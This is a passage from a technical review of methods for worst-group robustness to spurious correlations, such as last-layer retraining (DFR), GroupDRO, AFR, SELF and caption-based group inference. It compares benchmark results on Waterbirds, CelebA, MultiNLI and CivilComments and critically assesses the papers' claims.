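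Mean accuracy is a better guide to WGA after DFR than WGA before the refit is. On CelebA, the highest WGA before the refit was 51%, from a ResNet-101 with a mean accuracy of 95.45%. ConvNext XLarge, a newer convolutional network, had a mean accuracy of 96.2%, and the networks with the highest mean accuracy also did best after DFR.

ConvNext Large, pretrained on the larger ImageNet-22k dataset, reached 97.2% on Waterbirds and 92.2% on CelebA after ERM and DFR, 6.1 and 2.8 points above the refitted ResNet-50. On WILDS-FMOW, a smaller ConvNext reached 50.6%, nine points above ResNet-50. Izmailov and colleagues found no qualitative difference between convolutional networks and vision transformers.

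Much of this quality comes from pretraining, especially on Waterbirds. With no training on Waterbirds, one ConvNext Large network reached 94.0% after DFR, and training on the dataset raised this only to 94.3%. ImageNet-22k includes many of the same bird types as classes. Izmailov and colleagues therefore advise against using Waterbirds as the main measure of feature learning. The near-tie between ERM and GroupDRO on Waterbirds is also weaker evidence as a result, since any training method has little room to improve on features that good.

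CelebA is a better test. The best network reached 88.3% without training on CelebA and 92.2% with it. Izmailov and colleagues also fitted a balanced linear classifier to predict the spurious feature instead of the class. For many networks, gender became harder to predict from the features during ordinary training (ERM) on CelebA, although ERM does nothing to discourage networks from using gender.

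They also compared ways of pretraining a ResNet-50. Supervised pretraining on ImageNet worked best, and three methods that learn from images without labels came close. Networks trained from random weights did poorly on Waterbirds and WILDS-FMOW but trailed by much less on CelebA, which has over 160,000 training images.

Regularization mostly affected the last layer. On CelebA, training without weight decay (a penalty on large weights) gave the lowest WGA before the refit but the highest after it. The gap before the refit was about five points from the best setting. The strong weight decay that GroupDRO needs on CelebA therefore probably helps the last layer more than the features. WILDS-FMOW was the only dataset where some weight decay seemed to improve the features.

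Data augmentation brought small gains and some larger losses. AugMix, which blends several distorted copies of an image, did best on each dataset. MixUp, which blends pairs of different images, cut WGA after DFR on WILDS-FMOW from 42% to 30%. Erasing random blocks of the image hurt on Waterbirds, possibly because a block is more likely to hide the whole bird than the whole background. In support, Izmailov and colleagues report that the background was easier to predict from the features after such training (91.8% against 91.4%), but the difference is within the variation between runs.

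### When the final features fall short

These experiments show that GroupDRO's features are about as good as ERM's, but not that either set is good enough. Le and colleagues offer evidence that ERM's features fall short. On skin-lesion photographs, DFR improved accuracy on malignant lesions but reduced it on benign ones.

The results for the other groups in that experiment suggest that the coloured patch was not the main problem. ERM correctly classified 65.0% of the malignant lesions with a pasted patch and 64.4% of those without. Patches appeared in 46% of the benign training photographs, and if the network had relied heavily on them as a sign of a benign lesion, pasting one onto malignant lesions should have lowered its accuracy. Its errors probably came mainly from the rarity of malignant lesions, since the training set had 1,914 of them and 14,445 benign ones. That would also explain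 why a refit on equal numbers of both classes helped the malignant class at the expense of the benign one.

After DFR, accuracy was higher with a patch than without one, both for malignant lesions (98.6% against 85.8%) and for benign ones (95.8% against 77.7%). The experimenters pasted in every patch on a malignant lesion, while the benign photographs show real patches, so the new layer may have learned to tell pasted patches from real ones. It also had only 60 validation images per group to learn from, and DFR set 96% of its weights to zero, which leaves about 80 of the 2,048 features.

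The individual features that responded to both the lesion and the patch are stronger evidence, because they contradict the idea that ERM always encodes core and spurious features separately. But Le and colleagues did not train a GroupDRO network, so their experiment doesn't show that full retraining would produce cleaner features.

Hameed and colleagues looked for core information in the earlier layers of a ResNet-50 trained by ERM. They joined the features of all layers and fitted a linear classifier to them on balanced data, with a penalty that pushes all the weights of an unhelpful feature towards zero together. They scored each feature by the size of its remaining weights and fitted a new classifier to the highest-scoring features on balanced validation data. They compared its WGA with that of ordinary DFR, averaged over five runs.

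| Dataset | DFR on last-layer features | DFR on features from all layers |
|---|---:|---:|
| CelebA | 86.0% ± 0.7 | 88.6% ± 0.5 |
| Waterbirds | 92.8% ± 0.4 | 90.9% ± 0.5 |
| HAM10000 (skin lesions) | 67.3% ± 2.6 | 69.7% ± 1.8 |

The results are weaker than the paper's claim of significant gains. The improvement on HAM10000 is about as large as the variation between runs. On Waterbirds, the method scored 1.9 points below DFR, which Hameed and colleagues describe as very close. The gain on CelebA is clear within their experiment, but it only brings WGA to the level DFR reached on last-layer features alone in other experiments (88.3% for Kirichenko and colleagues, 89.4% for Izmailov and colleagues).

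Most of the features the method kept came from the late layers. When Hameed and colleagues selected features on unbalanced data, more came from early layers, perhaps because those layers encode the spurious feature strongly. Earlier layers may therefore add a little to what DFR can use, but these results don't show that ERM networks routinely discard the core feature before the last layer.

### Regularizing the embedding

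A more direct approach is to train the features themselves to separate the classes and ignore the spurious feature. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) does this with a method called SCER. SCER computes each group's mean embedding, which is the mean of the features that enter the last layer, and uses these means to compute two directions. The spurious direction $\Delta_{\mathrm{spur}}$ is the average difference between groups with the same class and different backgrounds, and the core direction $\Delta_{\mathrm{core}}$ is the average difference between groups with different classes and the same background.

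Park and colleagues justify this with a formula for the worst-group error. Suppose the embeddings of each group follow a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution with the same covariance $\Sigma$, and the training data contain almost nothing but the two majority groups. For a last layer with weights $\beta$, let

$$s = \frac{\beta^\top \Delta_{\mathrm{spur}}}{\sqrt{\beta^\top \Sigma \beta}}, \qquad c = \frac{\beta^\top \Delta_{\mathrm{core}}}{\sqrt{\beta^\top \Sigma \beta}}.$$

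Here $s$ is how far a change of background moves the score, in standard deviations of the score within a group, and $c$ is how far a change of class moves it. The decision threshold lies midway between the two majority groups, so the mean score of waterbirds on water is $(c+s)/2$ above it. Moving the bird onto land subtracts $s$ and leaves waterbirds on land only $(c-s)/2$ above the threshold. If the background counts in favour of the correlated class, the worst-group error is therefore

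$$E = \Phi\left(\frac{s - c}{2}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. With $c=3$ and $s=1$, the error is $\Phi(-1)$, or 15.9%. With $s=0$ it falls to 6.7%.

SCER adds $\lambda_{\mathrm{spur}}\,s - \lambda_{\mathrm{core}}\,c$, estimated from the current network, to a loss that protects the worst group as GroupDRO does. It therefore needs a group label for every training example. But the formula alone doesn't justify changing the features, because both $s$ and $c$ depend on the last-layer weights $\beta$. With frozen features, $s=0$ if $\beta$ is perpendicular to $\Delta_{\mathrm{spur}}$. Changing the features helps only if that choice of $\beta$ makes $c$ too small, which happens when the core and spurious directions overlap heavily.

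With the same kinds of backbone, ResNet-50 for images and BERT for text, SCER and DFR had similar WGA on photographs. SCER reached 91.2% on Waterbirds against 91.0% for DFR, and 91.4% on CelebA against 90.4%. The gaps were wider on text: 76.8% against 68.5% on MultiNLI, and 74.0% against 69.6% on CivilComments, which has 16 overlapping groups. On ColorMNIST, a digit classification task in which colour is the spurious feature, SCER reached 73.6% and DFR 67.3%.

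Park and colleagues also ran SCER in the experimental set-up of Izmailov and colleagues, with four groups for CivilComments. It reached 77.9% on MultiNLI and 82.9% on CivilComments, which is 5.3 and 4.1 points above ERM with a refitted last layer. SCER's last layer is linear, so a linear classifier on its features can reach these scores. This is the best evidence here that training can improve the features, but it has two weaknesses. First, nobody refitted the last layer on SCER's features, and a refit that did not reach the best score ERM's features allow could explain part of the gap. On CivilComments, a refit on GroupDRO's features fell three points short in this way. Second, 77.9% on MultiNLI is almost the same as Sagawa and colleagues got from a well-tuned GroupDRO network.

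Park and colleagues also state that DFR fails completely when ERM cannot capture the core feature, such as when the training data has no minority groups. Kirichenko and colleagues' results contradict that example, since DFR reached 89.9% on Waterbirds with features learned only from majority groups, although it needed minority examples for the refit. When Park and colleagues removed one group from ColorMNIST, SCER reached 59.6% and GroupDRO 44.1%, but they did not test DFR there.

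### Self-supervised vision transformers

Most of these comparisons use ResNet-50, which is old. In *A^2*, Rammohan, Ha and Vondrick (2026) test DFR on frozen DINOv2 models, a family of vision transformers trained on unlabeled images. They compare DFR with iFAM, which learns which parts of an image matter and trains the transformer on those parts. iFAM uses only class labels, while DFR also needs group labels for its refit.

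The datasets are Waterbirds, two versions of Spawrious (a benchmark with controlled spurious correlations), and two sets of animal photographs from MetaShift. One MetaShift task is to tell cats from dogs. The other has eight kinds of animal, whose surroundings differ between training and testing, and its figures are worst-class accuracy. The iFAM column gives results with four and with eight image parts.

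| Dataset | DFR, small (21M weights) | DFR, small, with crops | DFR, base (86M) | iFAM, base (86M) | DFR, giant (1.1B) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Spawrious, one-to-one | 74.9% | 88.8% | 84.5% | 80.6% / 76.1% | 89.9% |
| Spawrious, many-to-many | 49.9% | 64.6% | 69.7% | 71.4% / 72.4% | 73.9% |
| Waterbirds | 90.4% | 91.0% | 94.0% | 96.0% / 96.1% | 96.4% |
| Cats and dogs | 54.5% | 67.7% | 65.9% | 72.1% / 73.5% | 74.2% |
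| Eight animals | 72.0% | 72.9% | 73.5% | 68.8% / 63.5% | 76.6% |

With the same base-size transformer, training the whole network beat last-layer retraining on three datasets and lost on two. Its largest win was about seven points on cats and dogs, so the frozen features left room for improvement there. On the animals in new surroundings, it lost by 4.7 points with four image parts and by 10 points with eight, perhaps because it had fitted the old surroundings too closely. DFR on the giant transformer beat iFAM on the base one on all five datasets, sometimes by less than a point. This agrees with Izmailov and colleagues' finding that a better pretrained network can make up for not training the features.

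Cropping improves the features without training the network. Rammohan and colleagues cut out and enlarge the parts of the image that a small transformer attends to most, pass these crops through the frozen network, and refit the last layer on the combined features. With the small transformer, this raised DFR's WGA by 13 to 15 points on both versions of Spawrious and on cats and dogs, but by less than a point on Waterbirds and the eight animals.

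The transformer's weights were the same with and without crops, so on those three datasets it could recognize the object better than its full-image features suggested, probably because those features mixed the object with its surroundings. Some of the gain may also come from fitting more features, since each crop adds its own set. The method depends on the class belonging to the main object in the picture, and Rammohan and colleagues name CelebA as a case where it fails without extra training.

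### A test with two probes

Anyone with group labels for a held-out set can run Izmailov and colleagues' comparison on their own task. A linear probe is a linear classifier fitted to frozen features to find out what they encode, and DFR's refitted last layer is one fitted on balanced data. The test needs an ERM network and a group-robust network, such as one trained with GroupDRO, and a balanced probe for each. Let $A_E$ and $A_R$ be the worst-group accuracies of the ERM and robust networks with their own last layers, and $P_E$ and $P_R$ the accuracies with the probes. The robust network's lead splits into three parts:

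$$A_R - A_E = (P_E - A_E) + (P_R - P_E) + (A_R - P_R).$$

The difference $P_E - A_E$ is the gain from retraining ERM's last layer, and $P_R - P_E$ is the further gain from using the robust network's features. The remainder, $A_R - P_R$, is how much better the robust network's own last layer is than its probe. On Waterbirds, GroupDRO's lead over ERM of 21.8 points splits into 22.2, −1.2 and 0.8. On CivilComments, its lead of 19.4 points splits into 17.8, −1.5 and 3.1. A large remainder, as on CivilComments, suggests that the probes don't extract everything useful from the features.

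Both networks should start from the same pretrained weights. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* applied GroupDRO to networks already trained with ERM, whose losses were often so low that the weights hardly changed. Comparing such a network's features before and after GroupDRO would show no difference, but only because GroupDRO had so little effect on the weights.

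The probes must also be fitted in the same way, on data that neither network has seen in training. Kirichenko and colleagues found a 20-point gap on CelebA between two ways of balancing the groups, which could easily be mistaken for a difference in features. Whitening the features can also change the result, even though it is a linear transformation that adds no information. It removes the correlations between features and gives each the same variance. *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (2026) found that it improved DFR on Waterbirds when every group counts equally towards accuracy. With a self-supervised transformer on CelebA, whitening did no better than giving each feature the same variance. It would help to try several versions of the probe, each on both networks.

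Choosing the training checkpoint by its WGA before the refit is also a mistake because, as *ProME* (2026) points out, a checkpoint with low WGA can still hold features that allow a stronger classifier. *ProME* fits a balanced last layer to each saved checkpoint and keeps the checkpoint and last layer with the highest validation WGA. The same can be done for both networks here, but the final comparison then needs separate test data, because the validation score of the winning pair will be too optimistic.

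The CelebA test set has only 180 blond men, so an accuracy of 90% on that group has a standard error of $\sqrt{0.9 \times 0.1/180}$, or 2.2 points. Both probes classify the same photographs, so the difference between their accuracies is usually somewhat more precise than that, but a lead of one or two points is still not a good reason to retrain a whole network.

The full test includes the compute-heavy training run that last-layer retraining is supposed to avoid, so it makes sense to start with the parts that need less compute. Probing a few pretrained networks requires training only the last layer, and on Waterbirds this alone gave 94.0%. The next step is to train the best one by ERM and probe it again. GroupDRO is worth running only if that score is still too low for the application. If probing the GroupDRO network gives a clearly better score, full retraining has improved the features.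 If the score is just as low, a larger pretrained network, crops of the main object or features from earlier layers are more promising than another training objective.

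## Retraining the last layer with groups guessed from the model's errors

DFR and GroupDRO use group labels to fit their weights. Several other methods fit theirs using only class labels and the errors of an ERM network, though most still use a validation set with group labels to choose their settings. Inferring groups from captions or language models is worth the effort only if it works better than these methods.

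### Balancing only the classes

The simplest substitute for balancing groups is balancing classes. LaBonte, Muthukumar and Kumar (2023), in *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations*, refitted the last layer of an ERM network on half of the validation set, drawing each class equally often. They also reran DFR with the same fitting procedure, so the two methods differ only in what they balance. The ERM networks in the table were trained on the held-out data as well as the training set.

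| Method | Waterbirds WGA | CelebA WGA | CivilComments WGA | MultiNLI WGA |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| ERM, no balancing | 81.6% | 44.5% | 59.1% | 69.1% |
| ERM, equal classes | 81.9% | 67.2% | 61.4% | 69.2% |
| New last layer, no balancing | 88.0% | 41.9% | 57.6% | 64.6% |
| New last layer, equal classes | 92.6% | 73.7% | 80.4% | 64.7% |
| New last layer, equal groups (DFR) | 92.4% | 87.0% | 81.8% | 70.8% |

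Retraining the last layer on class-balanced data reached on average 94% of DFR's worst-group accuracy, against 76% without balancing. The plain ERM network reaches 77% of DFR's accuracy, so retraining without balancing gained nothing on average. Results with balancing varied widely by dataset, matching or nearly matching DFR on Waterbirds and CivilComments but falling 13 points short on CelebA and six on MultiNLI.

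The group sizes explain most of this pattern. In CivilComments, balancing the classes gives every group between 19% and 31% of the data, close to the 25% that equal groups would have. In CelebA, blond men are only 5.7% of the blond class, so balancing the classes raises their share of the data from 0.9% to 2.9%, still far below 25%. MultiNLI's classes are already equal, so balancing them changes nothing. The Waterbirds validation set has equal numbers of each background within each class, so balancing the classes also balances the groups.

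LaBonte and colleagues also measured how much worst-group data is needed to retrain the last layer. They started from a CelebA set with 92 images in each group and replaced blond men with blond women, which kept the classes equal in size. WGA was 88.7% with all 92 blond men, 78.2% with 23 and 61.1% with about two, compared with 44.1% for plain ERM. Retraining with 23 blond men therefore gave about three quarters of the improvement over ERM that retraining with all 92 gave.

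A held-out set often has to be taken from the training data. LaBonte and colleagues trained a class-balanced network on 95% of the training set, retrained its last layer on the other 5% with equal classes, and compared it with a class-balanced network trained on the full set. They used no group labels, even for tuning. Worst-group accuracy rose from 66.3% to 74.1% on CelebA and from 60.2% to 80.7% on CivilComments, barely changed on Waterbirds, and fell from 67.4% to 64.4% on MultiNLI. They called the improvement a "free lunch" and left its cause open, since both parts of the data are equally skewed.

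### Examples on which two networks disagree

To get closer to DFR on CelebA and MultiNLI, LaBonte and colleagues proposed selective last-layer finetuning (SELF). Its best version compares the converged ERM network $f$ with a copy $g$ saved early in training, at 10%, 20% or 50% of the way through. It runs both on the held-out set $X$ and picks the $n$ examples on which their predicted probabilities differ most:

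$$D = \arg\max_{S \subseteq X,\; |S| = n}\; \sum_{x \in S} d\big(f(x), g(x)\big),$$

where $d$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of the difference between two probability distributions. Someone then supplies the class labels of these $n$ examples, where $n$ is 20, 100 or 500. SELF fine-tunes the last layer on them with equal classes, starting from the ERM weights so that it does not overfit such a small set.

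The two-feature example from the section on DFR shows why disagreement between the early and converged networks finds minority examples. The bird feature is +1 for a waterbird, and the background feature is +2 for water and −2 for land. Suppose the early network weights these features by 0.5 and 0.9, and the converged network weights them by 0.8 and 0.6. A waterbird on water scores 2.3 in the early network and 2.0 in the converged one, a difference of 0.3. A waterbird on land scores −1.3 and −0.4, a difference of 0.9. After the scores are converted to probabilities, the divergence between the two networks' predictions is about twenty times as large for the waterbird on land.

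The differences between the two networks stay the same if they swap weights, so it does not matter which one relies more on the background. LaBonte and colleagues prove a version of this for two networks that share features and differ only in how they weight them. This matters on CivilComments, where WGA falls as ERM training goes on. Methods such as JTT assume that the early network is more biased, but on CivilComments the later network is more biased.

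| Fine-tuning set | Waterbirds WGA | CelebA WGA | CivilComments WGA | MultiNLI WGA |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Random examples | 91.1% ± 1.9 | 80.2% ± 6.4 | 80.5% ± 1.6 | 65.0% ± 4.0 |
| Highest loss in the converged network | 92.6% ± 0.8 | 83.0% ± 6.1 | 62.7% ± 4.6 | 72.2% ± 2.2 |
| Largest disagreement with the early network | 93.0% ± 0.3 | 83.9% ± 0.9 | 79.1% ± 2.1 | 70.7% ± 2.5 |

Selecting examples by disagreement came within about three points of DFR on all four datasets. Random selection also did well, reaching 80.2% on CelebA, compared with 73.7% for class-balanced retraining on the whole held-out set. More than half of SELF's gain on CelebA may therefore come from brief fine-tuning with settings chosen by validation WGA, rather than from how the examples were selected. Selecting by disagreement did make the CelebA result much more stable.

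Group balance in the selected sets may not fully explain WGA. On CelebA, blond men made up 25% of the highest-loss examples, exactly their share in a balanced set, but only 2% of the examples chosen by disagreement. Both sets led to a WGA of about 84% to 85%. On CivilComments, 51% of the highest-loss examples were toxic comments that mention an identity, twice the balanced share, but WGA was about 63%. The fine-tuned layer got 0.4% of those selected comments right. A linear layer could not fit them on the frozen features, perhaps because many had wrong class labels or were very ambiguous.

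### Weights from the probability of the correct class

Automatic feature reweighting (AFR) keeps all the held-out examples and gives each one a weight. Qiu, Potapczynski and colleagues (2023), in *Simple and Fast Group Robustness by Automatic Feature Reweighting*, split the training set at random, trained a network by ERM on 80% of it and refitted the last layer on the remaining 20%. The weight of held-out example $i$ is

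$$\mu_i = \frac{\beta_{y_i}\, e^{-\gamma \hat p_i}}{\sum_{j} \beta_{y_j}\, e^{-\gamma \hat p_j}}.$$

Here $\hat p_i$ is the probability that the ERM network gives to the correct class, so $e^{-\gamma \hat p_i}$ is larger for examples the network gets wrong, and $\gamma$ controls how much larger. At $\gamma = 0$ this factor is 1 for every example, and AFR reduces to class-balanced retraining. The factor $\beta_y$ is one divided by the number of held-out examples in class $y$, which makes up for unequal class sizes. The denominator makes the weights sum to one.

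On Waterbirds, the held-out 20% contains about 736 landbirds and 223 waterbirds. With $\gamma = 4.4$, we can compare a landbird on land that the network classifies confidently with a waterbird on land that it badly misclassifies.

| Quantity | Landbird on land, correct | Waterbird on land, wrong |
|---|---:|---:|
| Probability of the correct class, $\hat p$ | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Error factor, $e^{-4.4 \hat p}$ | 0.0153 | 0.8025 |
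| Class factor, $\beta$ | 1/736 | 1/223 |
| Product before normalization | 0.0000208 | 0.00360 |

The misclassified waterbird is weighted 173 times as heavily as the landbird. The error factor contributes a ratio of 52 and the class factor a ratio of 3.3. A waterbird on land that the network classifies correctly with a probability of 0.95 is weighted only 3.3 times as heavily as the landbird, because the formula does not include the background.

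The groups' total weights are close to equal. At $\gamma = 4.4$, Qiu and colleagues found that landbirds on land get 23% of the weight, landbirds on water 15%, and each of the two waterbird groups 31%. AFR then minimizes the weighted loss plus a penalty $\lambda \lVert \phi - \hat\phi \rVert^2$ that keeps the new last-layer weights $\phi$ near the ERM weights $\hat\phi$.

AFR reached a WGA of 90.4% on Waterbirds, 82.0% on CelebA and 73.4% on MultiNLI while adding about 6% to ERM's training time. JTT, which retrains the whole network, was 3.7 points behind on Waterbirds and less than a point behind on the other two. Correct-N-Contrast, which also retrains the whole network without group labels, was behind AFR on Waterbirds at 88.5% but well ahead on CelebA at 88.8%. It pulls together the features of examples that share a class but got different predictions from a first network, and pushes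 apart those that share a prediction but not a class. Among methods that use a first network's errors, only one that changes the features has nearly matched GroupDRO's WGA of 88.9% on CelebA.

Qiu and colleagues attributed AFR's weakness on CelebA to its weights. Blond women are the second-worst group and far outnumber blond men, so upweighting misclassified blond images mostly favours the women. When $\gamma$ is low, blond men get too little weight, and when it is high, accuracy falls on people who are not blond. The same procedure reached 86% with weights computed from the true groups.

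They then trained a small neural network to find the best possible weights from the ERM predictions and the class alone, and it could not balance the groups on CelebA either. This suggests that AFR is limited by the information in these inputs, not by its formula. A group label supplies the missing information if it is inferred from the person's gender rather than from the classifier's mistakes.

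AFR's WGA also depends on $\gamma$. Without tuning or a penalty, it ranged from 72.3% at $\gamma = 1$ to 84.4% at $\gamma = 4$ on Waterbirds, and from 61.0% at $\gamma = 8$ to 81.1% at $\gamma = 2$ on CelebA. Tuning needs very few group labels. On Waterbirds, five labelled validation images were enough to get nearly all of AFR's gain, while DFR overfitted to the same five and did worse than ERM.

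### Why a new last layer can help on skewed data

The "free lunch" seemed to suggest that refitting the last layer has an advantage of its own. Hill and colleagues first tried to explain it with two known effects. In neural collapse, the features of each class shrink towards the class mean as training continues. The majority group contributes most of that mean, so the last layer would fit the majority group, but held-out features would not have collapsed in this way. Gradient descent without a penalty would then move the new layer towards the maximum-margin classifier, whose boundary lies as far as possible from the nearest examples. Under certain conditions, that classifier has the best worst-group accuracy.

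They measured collapse with

$$\mathcal{NC}_1 = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{Y}|}\,\mathrm{tr}\big(\Sigma_A \Sigma_R^{\dagger}\big),$$

where $|\mathcal{Y}|$ is the number of classes, $\Sigma_A$ is the covariance of the features within classes, $\Sigma_R$ is the covariance of the class means, and $\dagger$ marks a pseudo-inverse. The measure goes to zero under full collapse. For a ResNet-50, the two matrices would take 150 GiB of memory, so they estimated the trace from a few random vectors instead.

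Neither effect appeared. The measure dropped in the first few epochs and then stayed roughly level, even when training ran more than three times as long as usual. It was similar on training and held-out data. The new last layer was still some way from the maximum-margin solution after ten times the usual number of steps. A group's smallest margin on the held-out set was a poor predictor of its test accuracy, with correlations of about 0.28 on Waterbirds and between −0.14 and 0.06 on CivilComments.

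Hill and colleagues concluded that the balance of the held-out set explains most of the gain. Their main evidence is the experiment that varied the balance of the ERM data and the held-out data separately. The relationship is weaker on some datasets. On CelebA, when the held-out set's minority groups were a fifth the size of its majority groups, the correlation between the two kinds of training fell to 0.35. On MultiNLI, full group balance lowered WGA, and other work suggests that giving the majority groups extra weight works best there.

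They also tested the idea on the benchmarks with their natural proportions, taking the Waterbirds held-out set from the training data instead of the more balanced validation set. With a held-out set as imbalanced as the training set and no class balancing, retraining the last layer no longer beat ERM on any of the four datasets, allowing for variation between runs.

The improvement on CelebA and CivilComments in the 2023 experiments still needs explaining. Hill and colleagues point out that the ERM network in that comparison was trained with rare classes sampled more often to balance them, which works badly on these two datasets when the whole network is trained. This cannot fully explain the improvement on CivilComments, where ERM without class balancing reached 63.8%, 17 points below the refitted layer. The remaining gap is consistent with their account of balance, because balancing the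 classes nearly balances the groups in CivilComments. AFR is also consistent with it, because its weights raise the effective share of the minority groups.

A few results fit less well. Three combinations of class-balancing methods on CelebA and CivilComments did better with a new last layer than any ERM network, by at least one standard deviation. SELF's result on its CelebA set with 2% blond men also remains unexplained. *Group Robustness under the Microscope* (Zhang, 2025) reaches the same conclusion about balance, but the thesis is not independent confirmation because Zhang also worked on the paper by Hill and colleagues.

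### Class balancing in full fine-tuning

Class balancing is harder to use when every weight can change. LaBonte, Hill and colleagues (2024), in *The Group Robustness is in the Details*, compared three ways of balancing classes. Subsetting deletes examples from the larger classes, upsampling draws examples from the rare classes more often, and upweighting gives them more weight in the loss. They trained the networks until the training loss was close to zero, which on CelebA meant training about three times longer than usual.

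On CelebA and CivilComments, WGA rose and then collapsed during training with upsampling and upweighting, ending no better than without balancing. On CelebA, upsampling shows the network each blond image almost six times as often as any other. LaBonte and colleagues believe that the network memorizes the few blond men, so they no longer help it classify new ones. Stopping early seems to prevent the collapse, but choosing when to stop usually requires group labels.

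Subsetting avoids the repetition and did best on CelebA, with a WGA of 74.1%. It did harm on Waterbirds, because cutting the 3,682 landbirds to 1,113, the number of waterbirds, leaves only about 56 of the 184 landbirds on water. Subsetting therefore suits datasets where the rare group is in the smaller class, but does harm where the larger class also has a rare group.

Their remedy was to delete part of the larger class, then upsample the smaller one until the two were equal. Reducing the class ratio to 2:1 before upsampling gave 81.1% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, and 3:1 gave 77.6% on CivilComments, better than any single method on either dataset. Selecting settings by worst-class accuracy, which needs no group labels, led to the same choices as selecting by worst-group accuracy. Larger pretrained networks also did better with suitable balancing, but the same or worse without it.

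Even with balanced classes, the features of the minority group within a class varied more along their main direction than those of the majority group in nearly every run.

Knowing the true groups does not solve the repetition problem. When Hill and colleagues balanced the groups in full fine-tuning, WGA still collapsed on CelebA and CivilComments with upsampling and upweighting. Anyone who retrains a whole network with inferred labels therefore has to choose the balancing method as carefully as the labeller. Last-layer retraining was much less sensitive to the balancing used in the ERM stage. With equal classes, it recovered the WGA of the best class-balanced network even when the features came from a badly balanced one.

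### Retraining the network on inferred environments

A 2026 method combines full retraining with a new last layer. *ProME* represents each class by the mean of its normalized features and gives each training example a margin, its similarity to its own class mean minus its similarity to the nearest other one. It splits the training set at the median margin into two halves, which it calls environments. Examples in which the background contradicts the bird should mostly land in the low-margin half. *ProME* then continues training with a penalty for each environment $e$,

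$$\Big\lVert \nabla_{\alpha}\, R_e(\phi, \alpha w)\big|_{\alpha=1} \Big\rVert^2,$$

where $R_e$ is the loss in that environment, $\phi$ the features, $w$ the classifier and $\alpha$ a number that scales its scores. The penalty is zero when rescaling the scores would not lower the loss in either environment, which discourages features whose link to the class differs between the two.

The halves are not balanced groups, but the penalty only needs the environments to differ. Waterbirds has 240 minority images among 4,795, so even if all of them had low margins, the background would still match the bird in 90% of the low-margin half, compared with 100% of the other half.

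*ProME* reports an average worst-group accuracy of 87.0%, against 83.9% for the best method with the same access to group labels. The other methods' figures come from their own papers, with different training set-ups. *ProME* also fits its final layer to validation data with true group labels, so the three-point difference can't be attributed to the inferred environments alone.

### How accurate an inferred label has to be

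If balance explains most of the gain, the value of inferred labels depends on the group proportions they produce. Suppose a model identifies the background correctly in 95% of the Waterbirds images. As the first section showed, about half of the images it labels "waterbird on land" then have water backgrounds, and about half of those it labels "landbird on water" have land backgrounds. Sampling the inferred groups equally therefore makes each true minority group about 25% of its class, instead of 50%.

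LaBonte and colleagues tested this composition in their 2023 experiment that replaced worst-group images, and got a WGA of 83.2% on Waterbirds, compared with 90.4% for exact balance and 72.4% for ERM. By this estimate, a labelling error of 5% would lower WGA by about seven points but keep most of the gain over ERM. AFR's weights at $\gamma = 4.4$ are better balanced than this composition, with waterbirds on land getting half of their class's weight and landbirds on water about 39% of theirs.

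On CelebA, balancing with gender labels that are 95% accurate would raise blond men from 5.7% to about 27% of the blond class. The closest composition in the same experiment reached 83.7% worst-group accuracy, about the same as SELF's 83.9%. A labeller would probably need well over 95% accuracy to clearly beat SELF there, unless its mistakes fall mostly on large-group images that resemble the minority. Such errors would change which images the last layer learns from as well as how many, and the SELF results suggest that the choice of images can matter as much as balance.

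## Keywords from captions as group labels for full retraining

Methods such as AFR and SELF infer groups from a classifier's mistakes, and on CelebA AFR could not distinguish misclassified blond men from misclassified blond women. Bias-to-Text (B2T), by Kim and colleagues, uses the mistakes only to identify which property matters. It then applies the CLIP rule from the first section to label every training image, including those the classifier got right, by whether it shows that property, and retrains the whole network with GroupDRO on the resulting groups.

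### The keyword "man" from caption to group label

B2T starts with an ordinary ERM classifier and a validation set with class labels. On CelebA, the classifier gets 86.0% of the blond validation images right. *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* lists 2,874 blond women and 182 blond men in the validation set, so the classifier gets about 430 of these 3,056 images wrong.

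A captioning model, ClipCap, writes a short description of each missed image. A keyword-extraction algorithm, YAKE, then picks up to 20 words or phrases from the descriptions. For the blond class the list includes "man", "player", "actor", "hair" and "premiere". Most of these are what any captioner would write about celebrities, so the next step is to check which of them fit the missed images better than the others. For a keyword $a$, the score is

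$$s(a) = \frac{1}{|D_{\mathrm{wrong}}|}\sum_{x \in D_{\mathrm{wrong}}} \cos\big(f_{\mathrm{image}}(x), f_{\mathrm{text}}(a)\big) \;-\; \frac{1}{|D_{\mathrm{correct}}|}\sum_{x \in D_{\mathrm{correct}}} \cos\big(f_{\mathrm{image}}(x), f_{\mathrm{text}}(a)\big),$$

where $D_{\mathrm{wrong}}$ and $D_{\mathrm{correct}}$ are the images of the class that the classifier got wrong and right, and the two encoders are CLIP's. "Man" scores 1.06 in one of Kim and colleagues' tables and 1.22 in another, "hair" scores 0.02 and "actress" −1.28. Some Waterbirds keywords score above 3, which a difference of two cosines cannot reach, so the published scores are evidently multiplied by a constant, probably 100.

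Kim and colleagues keep keywords that score above 1.0, and "man" is the only such keyword in the blond class. The classifier is correct on 38.2% of the images associated with "man". Its accuracy is even lower for "player", at 27.8%, but that keyword scores only 0.42, probably because few of the misclassified images show players. The score is therefore higher for properties that are common among the errors. In the non-blond class, no keyword scores above 0.50.

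Next, CLIP sorts all 162,770 training images into men and others. The prompts for men use the words "man" and "male", and the prompts for the other group omit them, so the choice is roughly between "a photo of a man" and "a photo of a celebrity". Combining these labels with the recorded hair colour gives four groups. GroupDRO then trains a ResNet-50 from ImageNet weights for 50 epochs, and Kim and colleagues choose its settings by validation WGA. They don't specify whether the validation groups are annotated or inferred. If they are annotated, B2T removes the need to annotate the training set but not the validation set.

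On Waterbirds, the keywords are more specific than the groups. They include "bamboo forest" and "woods" for misclassified waterbirds, and "seagull", "beach" and "lake" for misclassified landbirds. Kim and colleagues sorted these words into a land list and a water list before labelling, so the inferred groups have the same structure as the true ones. On a new problem, someone would have to decide how to sort the keywords without knowing the true groups. Kim and colleagues describe B2T as an aid to human judgment, not a replacement for it.

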